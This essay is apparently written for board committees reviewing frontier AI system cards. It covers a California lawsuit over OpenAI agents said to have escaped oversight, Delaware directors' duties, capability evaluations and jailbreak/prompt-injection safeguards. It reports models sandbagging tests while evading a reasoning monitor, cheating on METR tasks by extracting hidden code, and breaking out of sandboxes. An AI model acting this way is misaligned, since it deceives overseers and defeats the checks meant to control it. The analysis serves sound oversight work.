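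California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but spent weeks ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also seeks civil penalties, which the law limits to $2,500 per violation, though the total could be large if a court counts many violations.

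OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If Bonta's theory succeeds, a developer could be liable even for safety statements that SB 53 doesn't cover, because his claim doesn't depend on a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A committee reviewing a draft card would then have reason to check its general assurances as carefully as its figures.

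In the same month, four advocacy groups prepared a suit under the same law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order, so the rule that only the Attorney General can collect SB 53's penalties does not apply. Private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property through the unfair practice, which may be difficult for these groups. The captions of the two complaints list companies and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants, but no individual directors.

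### The directors' duty of oversight

The law of the state where a company is incorporated sets its directors' duties. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, so the Delaware cases do not bind the courts that would judge its directors.

The duty of oversight comes from *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after investigations into payments to doctors for referring patients. Shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented this. The judge approved a small settlement because he thought the shareholders would probably lose. He also said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to the board, and that they would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure to do so.

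Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Plaintiffs can make a claim by showing either that directors made no real effort to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its reports. The court treated both as breaches of the duty of loyalty, which matters because Delaware companies can excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

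*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows the first kind of failure. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 listeria in its products killed three people. The company had safety manuals, and government inspectors visited its plants. But the board had no committee for food safety, set aside no regular time to discuss it, and did not require management to report on it. Managers had received several alarming test results in the years before the deaths, and the board's minutes gave no sign that the directors had heard about them. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for an ice-cream maker and the board had no system of its own for overseeing it.

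*In re Clovis Oncology* (2019) concerned the second kind. Clovis had no drug on the market and was relying on a treatment for lung cancer. Under the trial's protocol, a patient counted as responding only if a later scan confirmed that the tumour had shrunk. Clovis also counted unconfirmed responses and reported a response rate of about 60%, when the confirmed rate was closer to 30%. The directors knew the protocol, and according to the complaint they received reports showing that management wasn't following it. The judge refused to dismiss the claim that they had ignored these warnings.

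In *In re Boeing* (2021), shareholders sued after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board had an audit committee that dealt with risk in general, but no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The board didn't discuss safety regularly, and employees' safety complaints had no reliable way to reach the directors. After the first crash, the complaint alleged, the board treated the accident mainly as a problem for the company's reputation. The judge let the shareholders pursue claims that the directors had failed to set up a system for monitoring safety and had ignored warning signs. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

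These three decisions only allowed the suits to continue. The judges had to assume that the shareholders' factual allegations were true, and none found that a director had broken the duty.

### Why most claims fail

The judge in *Caremark* called a failure-of-oversight claim against directors "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. A shareholder brings the suit on the company's behalf, but the board normally decides whether the company sues. The shareholder therefore has to show that too many directors are compromised for the board to decide fairly, usually because they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves.

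A shareholder suing the directors must allege specific facts before gaining the usual power to demand evidence from the other side. Delaware lets shareholders inspect some company records first, and the plaintiff in *Marchand* relied heavily on board minutes. If a committee discussed a model's safety for three hours but its minutes record only that it "received an update", they will not help its members much.

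Bad faith is the hardest thing to show, because it means that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Directors who were only slow, careless or mistaken have not acted in bad faith. A claim that the company had no reporting system usually fails if it had even a poor one, and a disaster does not prove that anyone ignored a warning.

A case about the software company SolarWinds is perhaps the closest to a frontier developer's situation. Hackers hid malicious code in the company's updates, which thousands of customers installed. Shareholders sued the directors, alleging that the board had gone about two years without discussing cybersecurity. A Delaware judge dismissed the suit in 2022 because the directors had assigned the subject to committees and the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law on cybersecurity. Oversight suits have mostly succeeded where directors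 overlooked violations of the law, and the judge doubted that neglecting an ordinary business risk would be enough to make directors liable.

### How far the cases reach a system card

No Delaware court has decided how the duty of oversight applies to the release of an AI model, so any claim about how these cases apply to a system card is a prediction.

A court would probably first look for a legally binding rule that is central to the business. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their models much as Blue Bell depended on ice cream, whereas Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. SB 53 may matter more here than its small penalties suggest, because a company that breaks its own safety framework now also breaks the law. Before SB 53, it would have broken only a promise, and the SolarWinds decision would have helped its directors. The White House Accord doesn't have this effect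 because it is voluntary. Courts have not yet decided whether SB 53 or the EU's rules are "mission critical" under Delaware law.

OpenAI's directors would have a good defense to a claim like the one in *Marchand*, because a board committee receives briefings on major releases. The warning signs that OpenAI's staff noticed before the Hugging Face attack may suggest that the reporting system was faulty, but the claim in *Marchand* was that the board had no such system. Directors are more exposed to that claim if their company's safety reviews stop at management level. Blue Bell also had safety procedures below the board, and the court did not accept them as a substitute for oversight by the directors.

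*Clovis* is the case most relevant to reading a card. Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test the version it will release. The directors' briefing shows that staff tested an earlier checkpoint, but the draft card presents the results as the final model's. If the directors notice this and let the developer publish the card, a shareholder could argue that they ignored a warning about a misleading statement that SB 53 prohibits.

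The comparison is imperfect, however, because Clovis was running its trial under a protocol that it expected regulators to apply, while AI developers design most of their own tests and change them between releases. An unusual method is also much less of a problem when the card discloses it. OpenAI, for example, reported Astra's score on the laboratory test both with and without counting refusals as correct, rather than giving only the more favorable figure.

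In 2023, a Delaware decision about McDonald's extended the duty of oversight to senior officers. Shareholders who sue over a breach of this duty do so on the company's behalf, so they can recover only its losses, such as fines and settlements, and any money goes to the company. If a model harmed many people outside the company without costing its developer anything, shareholders would have no loss to recover.

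### What public benefit status changes

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. A director therefore has a firm legal basis for voting to delay a profitable model for the public's sake, although courts already give directors of ordinary companies wide freedom to make such decisions.

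The law does much less to compel a delay. Directors of a public benefit corporation generally satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and a sensible person could approve it. The public cannot sue to enforce that duty. Shareholders can, but in a private company they must together hold at least 2% of the shares, a stake worth billions of dollars at the largest developers. Directors also still have the ordinary duty of oversight, and no court has decided whether a safety mission makes it stricter.

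OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the board of the Foundation, which has no shareholders. A shareholder's oversight suit would concern the directors of the business, so a shareholder could try to sue the committee members who sit on both boards. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board. If he ignored a serious warning about a model, the attorneys general of Delaware and California would be more likely than any shareholder to have a case against him.

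## Judging whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability

OpenAI defines its capability thresholds in words, and no test measures them directly. For example, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI can't test this by having novices try to build a weapon, so its specialists run safer tests and use the results to argue whether the model has reached the threshold. A committee reviewing a finding of "High" or "not Critical" is mostly reviewing that argument.

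### From a written threshold to a test score

Specialists at OpenAI think that one of the main things stopping novices now is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially the troubleshooting that people learn by doing. They picked four tests of this skill and set an indicative threshold for each based on how human experts performed. On three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score an expert would need to beat 80% of their peers.

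| Test | Experts behind the threshold | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal troubleshooting virology | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | The experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

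Astra passed three of the four, one of them only after the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI treats the model as High, which it calls a precaution, and says studies of how much the model helps people in a real laboratory might still change the conclusion.

The argument is weaker if something other than laboratory skill holds novices back, because the tests then measure the wrong thing. The expert scores also come from only 12 scientists, so the 80th percentile depends on the results of two or three of them. A different dozen could have produced a noticeably different threshold.

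The tests also change between releases. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes a virology test with 350 questions, on which Sol scored 55.5%. Astra's version had 322 questions and the same 31% threshold. The two scores are almost identical, but a reader who doesn't know which questions OpenAI removed can't tell whether the models are equally good at virology.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

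Testers may need only one well-documented success to show that a model has a capability. Ruling the capability out is much harder, because a model that has it may still fail a test if the testers give it too little time, poor tools or a badly worded task.

OpenAI's handling of Sol is a reasonable example of ruling out a capability threshold. To find out whether Sol had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI ran a test called VulnLMP. It gave Sol a large amount of computing power and had it look for flaws in widely used, well-protected software over several days. Sol found credible flaws but never turned one into a complete working attack. OpenAI's specialists thought Sol's main weakness was judging which leads deserved more work, and they concluded that its capability was High but not Critical.

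Sol had a real chance of succeeding in this test, so its failure is informative. But there was little reason to expect the conclusion to hold for long, because a somewhat better model might choose better leads. OpenAI has since retired VulnLMP, so nobody can compare Sol and Astra on the test that kept Sol's rating below Critical.

Sometimes a developer rules out a capability without testing for it. OpenAI did not run VulnLMP on the two smaller models in Sol's family because they had done worse than Sol on easier tests. It used the same reasoning to skip the Critical biology tests for GPT-6 Luna. This saves effort and is usually sensible, but if the tests underestimated the larger model, the conclusion about the smaller ones is based on the same mistake.

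A developer may find that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, that it has not, or that the possibility cannot be ruled out. OpenAI could not rule it out for Astra when it paused some internal work on 7 August. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), staff had reached this view the previous night, after a few days of test results. A committee should find out whether its own company would also act before it had proof, because some rules might treat a model as safe until someone proves that it is dangerous.

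A low score is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model may have underperformed deliberately. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would underperform without being told to. But OpenAI acknowledged that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it did, which weakens every finding that depends on Astra having failed a test.

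### Astra's hacking results

Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits (ways to attack a system through a flaw) of all severity levels, without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

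The strongest evidence that Astra had reached the threshold came from tests in which OpenAI's own experts had it attack a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened with extra protections against attack. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but gave no hints. Astra produced a working exploit for the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the commercial version, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

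*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, the firm's test on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Solving a challenge means breaking into a current, commonly used system under controlled conditions, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Astra's successes included browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group, called Elite.

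Both sets of results can be true. OpenAI's experts showed that Astra could defeat at least one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, but it may still have failed against other targets. OpenAI withheld the names and configurations of its targets, so outsiders can't tell whether the two organisations meant the same thing by "hardened". The working conditions also differed, since Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and subordinate agents.

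Seven challenges are also too few to rule much out. A model with a one-in-four chance of solving each Elite challenge would fail all seven about 13% of the time (0.75 to the seventh power). Irregular's result is good evidence that Astra can't solve such challenges routinely, but Astra might still solve some of them.

OpenAI could have argued for the lower rating. The threshold refers to "many" systems, but the card describes expert-led attacks on only two. The threshold also requires the model to work without human intervention, but a person noticed that the browser was missing some protections and gave Astra a new task. OpenAI has not explained how it weighed these points or Irregular's findings.

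I think the higher rating was right. If Astra isn't Critical, the mistake causes some delay for OpenAI and some unnecessary refusals for its users. If OpenAI had wrongly rated Astra High, it could have released the model with safeguards too weak for its capabilities. The company also treats its test results as a lower bound on capability, so a borderline result should count towards the higher rating.

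Comparisons between Astra and Sol need some care because Sol's score differs between the two cards. In the earlier card, OpenAI reported that Sol had solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, about 10%. In the Astra card, Sol's score is 34 of 226, or 15%. The number of challenges changed, and possibly other conditions did too. Comparing Sol's score from the earlier card with Astra's from the later one would suggest that the success rate had almost quadrupled, but on the same 226 challenges Astra's rate was about two and a half times Sol's.

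### Astra's biology results

OpenAI concluded that Astra did not reach the Critical threshold in biology. A model reaches that threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human help. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four of the biological prediction tests OpenAI used.

| Test | Indicative threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra's best reported score |
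|---|---|---|---|
| AAV Capsid Packaging Prediction | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 Protein Function Prediction | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 Cell-Entry Screen | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid Co-evolution (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 |

These thresholds are much less firmly grounded than the ones for High. For the High tests, OpenAI had measured what human experts could do. Here, it set the first test's threshold of 0.600 with guidance from internal and external experts. For the last three tests in the table, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for the phage test. OpenAI calls the numbers preliminary and says it expects to change some of them.

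OpenAI's threshold of 0.600 on the capsid test is an informed opinion about where specialists should start to worry. Nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at that score, or that one scoring 0.590 is safe. The threshold is still useful because OpenAI chose it in advance and can't easily dismiss it when a model crosses it, and because a score far below it is mildly reassuring.

Astra's score of 0.528 isn't far below the threshold. A simple, freely available biology model scores 0.288, and Astra is about three-quarters of the way from that baseline to the threshold. A committee could reasonably ask how much the 14 experts disagreed on the other three tests. A threshold deserves more weight if nearly all the experts chose numbers close to it than if OpenAI took the middle of a wide range. OpenAI hasn't published the individual answers.

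The lack of progress on the capsid test is also a little suspicious. GPT-5.5 scored 0.528, Sol 0.529 and Astra 0.528, although Astra is much better than the other two at many other tasks. Perhaps this skill has stopped improving, or something in the test is holding the models back. OpenAI described the test computer as having a graphics processor, which speeds up this kind of work, for Sol's test but only an ordinary processor for Astra's. If the hardware really changed, Astra's score may understate its ability. Astra's lower score than Sol's on the phage test also needs an explanation.

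A more basic problem is that all four tests concern design. OpenAI lists four other obstacles to a novel threat: coming up with ideas, laboratory work, practical operations and automating the laboratory. Weakness in design is good evidence that a model can't complete the whole process alone, but weaker evidence that it can't help an expert, who may already know how to do the design work and need help with something else.

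SecureBio's outside testing gave mixed results. Astra was about as good as Sol on a test of knowledge about human pathogens and worse on a broad biology test, but better on some tasks requiring independent work. A helpful-only version of Astra set a new high of 0.728 on a test called Advanced Screening Evasion, compared with 0.726 for Sol's helpful-only version. It also gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full credit, though the reviewers were unsure whether the answer would work in practice. The overall gain is tiny, but a committee should still ask about that answer, because one dangerous success may barely change an average score.

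Anthropic, like OpenAI, separates known threats from novel ones. It found that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. The two companies wrote their thresholds independently and use different tests, so Astra and Opus 5.5 may not be equally capable even though each reached the lower threshold and not the higher one.

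### How a good score can mislead

Contamination occurs when a model has seen a test's questions or answers during training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test in which models build exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Sol scored 78.5%, according to OpenAI. But in one task, Astra failed to exploit its assigned flaw and succeeded with a different one from its training data. OpenAI warned that the perfect score might therefore be too high.

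The company then built a fresh version with 20 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate on this version was 31.5%, about two-thirds below its original score. Much of that gap may come from a difference in scoring rather than from memory. On ExploitBench, a model gets five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks if any of them succeeds completely. The 31.5% seems to be an average over single attempts, since 31.5% of 20 isn't a whole number. A model that succeeded in 31.5% of attempts at every flaw would succeed at least once in five tries about 85% of the time.

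In the fresh test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before, so it can't have memorised them. Because the threshold is about unknown flaws, these two discoveries are more informative than the 100% score.

A test can also reveal part of the answer. In one of OpenAI's older biology tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but the instructions left this out to make the task harder. While reading transcripts, OpenAI's staff found that some intermediate checkpoints had inferred it from the name of a setting on the test computer, which contained the phrase "single_true". With that information, a model can guess correctly 20% of the time, and the test's threshold is 30%.

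OpenAI retired the test, partly for this reason. The released and helpful-only versions of Astra both scored 0.0% on it, while Sol had scored 7.6%. Guessing could earn 20%, so it is hard to attribute the zeros to a lack of skill alone, and OpenAI doesn't explain them. The leak is a good reason to have people read samples of what a model did, because the scores alone would not have revealed it.

A more ordinary problem is saturation, when models score so close to the most a test allows that it can no longer separate a good model from a better one. Sol scored 96.7% on OpenAI's internal hacking challenges, which the company then retired. The ceiling can be well below 100%, because some questions may be ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturated, even though Astra scored only 48.44% before the adjustment for refusals, because Sol had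 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 and the difference looked like noise. OpenAI may also retire the tacit-knowledge test for saturation, so it could soon lose two of the three tests that put Astra at High. Both tests can still support a finding of High, but they can't show how far beyond it a model has gone.

Cheating can make a model's test score almost meaningless. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon therefore depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

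| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may be unfair to a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model for something the test wasn't meant to measure. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which were the most informative. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

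METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. The judgement seems sensible, but a director who saw only METR's conclusion might think METR's own measurements had established it.

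### What a score on 41 tasks can show

Even a clean test has a margin of error, especially if it is short. As part of its assessment of AI self-improvement, OpenAI tests whether a model can find the causes of 41 real bugs from its research that each took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, which OpenAI says is below the indicative threshold for High.

OpenAI gives only the percentage, but 32 out of 41 is 78.05%, so Astra probably solved 32 of the bugs. If the 41 bugs are a fair sample of all the similar bugs that OpenAI's researchers meet, a 95% confidence interval gives a plausible range for the share of those bugs that Astra could solve. The method for calculating the interval would produce a range that contains the true share for about 95 of every 100 such samples.

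The Wilson interval, a standard version that works well for small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the score, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7805 and n = 41, this becomes (0.780 + 0.047 ± 0.135) ÷ 1.094, or about 63% to 88%. OpenAI uses the same method for error bars elsewhere in the card, though it does not report an interval for this score.

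The committee should next compare the interval with the threshold. It needs a number for the threshold to do this, but the card's text does not give one. OpenAI places the score below the threshold for High in the main text and below the threshold for Critical in an appendix. A threshold of 80% would be well inside the interval, and Astra would have passed it by solving one more bug, whereas 95% would be above the whole interval.

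On Sandbox Bench, which measures whether a model can break out of restricted software environments, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one. The confidence intervals for their success rates are wide, at about 27% to 65% for Astra and 1% to 22% for Sol, but they don't overlap. Twenty-two targets were therefore enough to show that Astra is better at these tasks, but too few to measure its success rate precisely.

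The interval accounts only for chance in which tasks ended up in the test. OpenAI's staff chose the 41 bugs, and if they tended to pick ones with clear solutions, Astra may do worse on other bugs. If they gave Astra too little time or poor tools, it may be able to score higher. When a developer uses a score to rule out a capability, the committee should compare the top of the interval with the threshold, which here means using 88% rather than the 78.05% in the card.

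## Judging whether the safeguards are sufficient

Once a company finds that its model has reached a capability threshold, it has to show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. The risk that remains with the safeguards in place is called residual risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that developers can "never reduce risks to precisely zero", though they can make them very small. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards inadequate.

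A claim that safeguards are sufficient has to specify the threat, because safeguards that stop an amateur may do little against a well-funded team. OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm: a malicious person could use it to attack well-protected systems, or the model could take a misaligned action. The second needs a separate argument because no attacker is involved.

### From a threat to a judgement

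The argument about misuse starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might attack, what they want and where they would need the model's help. The company then lists the layers of protection against the attacker and tests them separately and together. Finally, someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Astra card has three cyber scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack that disrupts critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems with "multibillion-dollar consequences". A $5 billion loss would fit the third scenario and count as catastrophic under California's SB 53, but would be far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for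 severe harm. OpenAI acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. A committee should therefore check which harm the safeguards are supposed to prevent.

The scenarios also affect which safeguards matter most. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single answer getting through because it expects a novice to need repeated, tailored help over many steps, which gives the safeguards many chances to work. In cybersecurity, one of its concerns is that a user could split an attack into steps that each look acceptable and spread them across several conversations or accounts.

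Astra has five main layers of protection against misuse:

- **Trained refusals.** The model itself declines harmful requests.
- **Classifiers.** A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model checks those against OpenAI's policy and can block a reply. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier looks for warning signs in the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while it is being written.
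- **Stricter limits for high-risk accounts.** The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.
- **Restricted access.** Only vetted users can get help with some sensitive work.
- **Investigation and bans.** Suspicious accounts go to automated review, and sometimes to a person. OpenAI can restrict, suspend or ban them.

Refusals and classifiers make each attempt less likely to succeed, and bans reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets. The stricter limits, and the monitoring with more context that OpenAI introduced for high-risk users, help only after OpenAI has identified an account as risky. A careful attacker with a new account would face the standard settings first.

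### Why a rate per attempt is not a rate per attacker

To test the refusals alone, OpenAI switched off the other layers and gave Astra a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that automated attackers had written to beat older GPT models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A 91.5% refusal rate may sound as though it would stop about nine attackers in ten, but an attacker can try again. If the model resists each attempt with probability r, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

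1 − rⁿ

For Astra, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. The refusal rate has a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4%, so this chance could plausibly be from 44% to 71%.

The same calculation applies to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for someone else. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's own test, compared with 96.23% for Sol.

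| Test | Model | Success in 1 attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreaks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 99.5% | Almost certain |
| Cyber jailbreaks | Astra | 8.5% | 59% | Almost certain |
| Prompt injection | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.8% | 32% | 98% |
| Prompt injection | Astra | 0.21% | 2% | 19% |

Prompt injection makes repeated attempts especially easy. An attacker who puts one malicious instruction on a popular web page gets a new attempt whenever an agent reads it. At Astra's failure rate, the attack would succeed about 210 times in 100,000 visits.

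These figures depend on the attempts being independent, which real attempts usually aren't. If 8.5% of the prompts in the cyber test always work on Astra and the others never do, an attacker who sends one prompt ten times still has only an 8.5% chance of success, not 59%. The chance can also be much higher than 59%, because attackers can learn from each refusal and share what they discover. Once someone finds a prompt that works reliably, everyone who has it can succeed almost every time.

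The choice of prompts could also bias the result in either direction. An attacker who studied Astra might write more effective prompts than those designed for older models. But most malicious users are probably less skilled than OpenAI's automated attackers.

Measuring repeated attempts directly is better. Gray Swan, the security-testing company, did this for prompt injection, using 1,810 selected attacks on a version of Astra with its safeguards on. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% against Sol. OpenAI's rate of 0.21% would imply only about 3% over 15 independent attempts. The two tests used different attacks, so their results don't contradict each other, but a committee that saw only OpenAI's rate would probably be too optimistic.

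OpenAI also ran a jailbreak test in which the attacker could respond to the model's answers over several turns. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts. It did better than earlier models. This result is more useful to a committee than the 91.5% because it accounts for persistent attackers.

### What the other layers add

The 59% applies to the model alone. If a classifier catches 90% of the harmful answers that get past Astra's refusals, the chance of success per attempt falls from 8.5% to 0.85%, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts falls to about 8%.

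That calculation assumes that the classifier is just as good at catching answers to the prompts that got past the model's refusals. If it catches only half of those answers, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 35%. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that they are less likely to fail together. This is sensible, but the committee would still need to see how often a single attack got past both.

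Bans matter more when an attacker needs several successes. Someone who needs four harmful answers and has an 8.5% chance of getting one on each attempt would need about 47 attempts on average. About 43 of those would fail, which gives OpenAI many chances to notice the account. A jailbreak that works every time removes most of this protection, because the attacker needs only four attempts.

OpenAI is particularly concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests with little adjustment. It thinks some probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources.

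### Testing all the layers together

OpenAI first tested Astra, with its safeguards on, against previously reported cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on known attacks. None produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench in the capability tests, so it could build these exploits. Either the safeguards stopped it or the jailbreaks made it less capable.

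The search for new methods was less reassuring. OpenAI's testers found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development, and the company then added protections against them. The testers had an advantage over real attackers because they could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. One part of the search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the attacking models. That number shows how hard OpenAI looked, but a committee would learn more from a chart of when testers found each jailbreak. If they were still finding new ones in the last week, more probably remain.

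The four private firms that OpenAI hired to look for jailbreaks found none that met OpenAI's criteria. To count, a jailbreak had to get Astra to do things that OpenAI's policies should block, and OpenAI also considered how much of the model's ability the jailbreak preserved. The test was fairly demanding because the firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. However, they may still have gotten some harmful answers.

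SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, also tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. In OpenAI's own biology test, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests and 97.0% of dual-use ones, which could serve legitimate or harmful work. SecureBio may have a different standard for what a model should refuse. When testing Sol, it also noted that the answers a model gives instead of refusing can vary widely in risk. Even so, someone should read Astra's answers to the 17% of requests it did not refuse and check whether any would help the attackers in OpenAI's scenarios.

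The results also depend on how good the testers are. Anthropic has offered rewards to outsiders who find jailbreaks, but it worried that this would not show what a more sophisticated attacker could do. It set a goal of building an internal method that finds at least as much as all those outsiders combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of several months of offering rewards for attacks on its biological weapons classifiers. Such a comparison gives a committee some idea of how much to trust a test that finds no jailbreaks.

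### What counts as enough

Even with good test results, people can disagree about whether the safeguards are sufficient. There are at least three standards a company could use.

The company could set a fixed bar in advance, for example that a skilled team with two months and a large budget must not be able to get a working exploit for an unknown flaw in a hardened system. A fixed bar doesn't become easier to meet because a competitor is careless or a launch date is close. Choosing the bar is hard because nobody has good data on how often people will attempt severe attacks or how much a given safeguard lowers their chance of success. OpenAI reports Astra's 91.5% refusal rate without saying what rate would have been too low.

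**A comparison with the previous model** is much easier to measure. Astra's failure rate on the cyber prompts is about a fifth of Sol's. But Astra is much more capable at hacking, so each failure could do more damage. If a successful jailbreak of Astra is more than five times as harmful as one of Sol, residual risk has gone up even though the refusal rate has improved.

The comparison may also overstate Astra's advantage because the prompts were designed to beat earlier models. On a similar test of high-risk biology prompts, Sol refused 5.8% and Astra 97.3%. OpenAI had released Sol with other layers of protection, and Sol's low score shows that it must have relied heavily on them against such attacks. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by Ryan, reports a November 2026 post in which Anthropic wrote that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model "scored better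 on a set of evals someone built".

The committee can compare the model with what is available elsewhere. If attackers can get the same help from a free model, blocking it in a new one may frustrate legitimate users without making anyone safer. OpenAI's announcement of its revised framework covers how the company would respond if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But every developer could point to the least careful one to justify weaker safeguards, and standards would fall across the industry. OpenAI's High threshold for biology avoids this problem by measuring a model's help against the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays the same as more capable models spread.

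A fixed bar is probably the best standard for a model at the Critical level. The comparison with Sol is still a useful check, because a safeguard that has become worse needs an explanation. The comparison with other products can't do much to justify Astra's release. OpenAI describes Astra as the most capable model it has broadly deployed, so a committee would need strong evidence that attackers could get equivalent help elsewhere.

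### OpenAI's wording and Anthropic's

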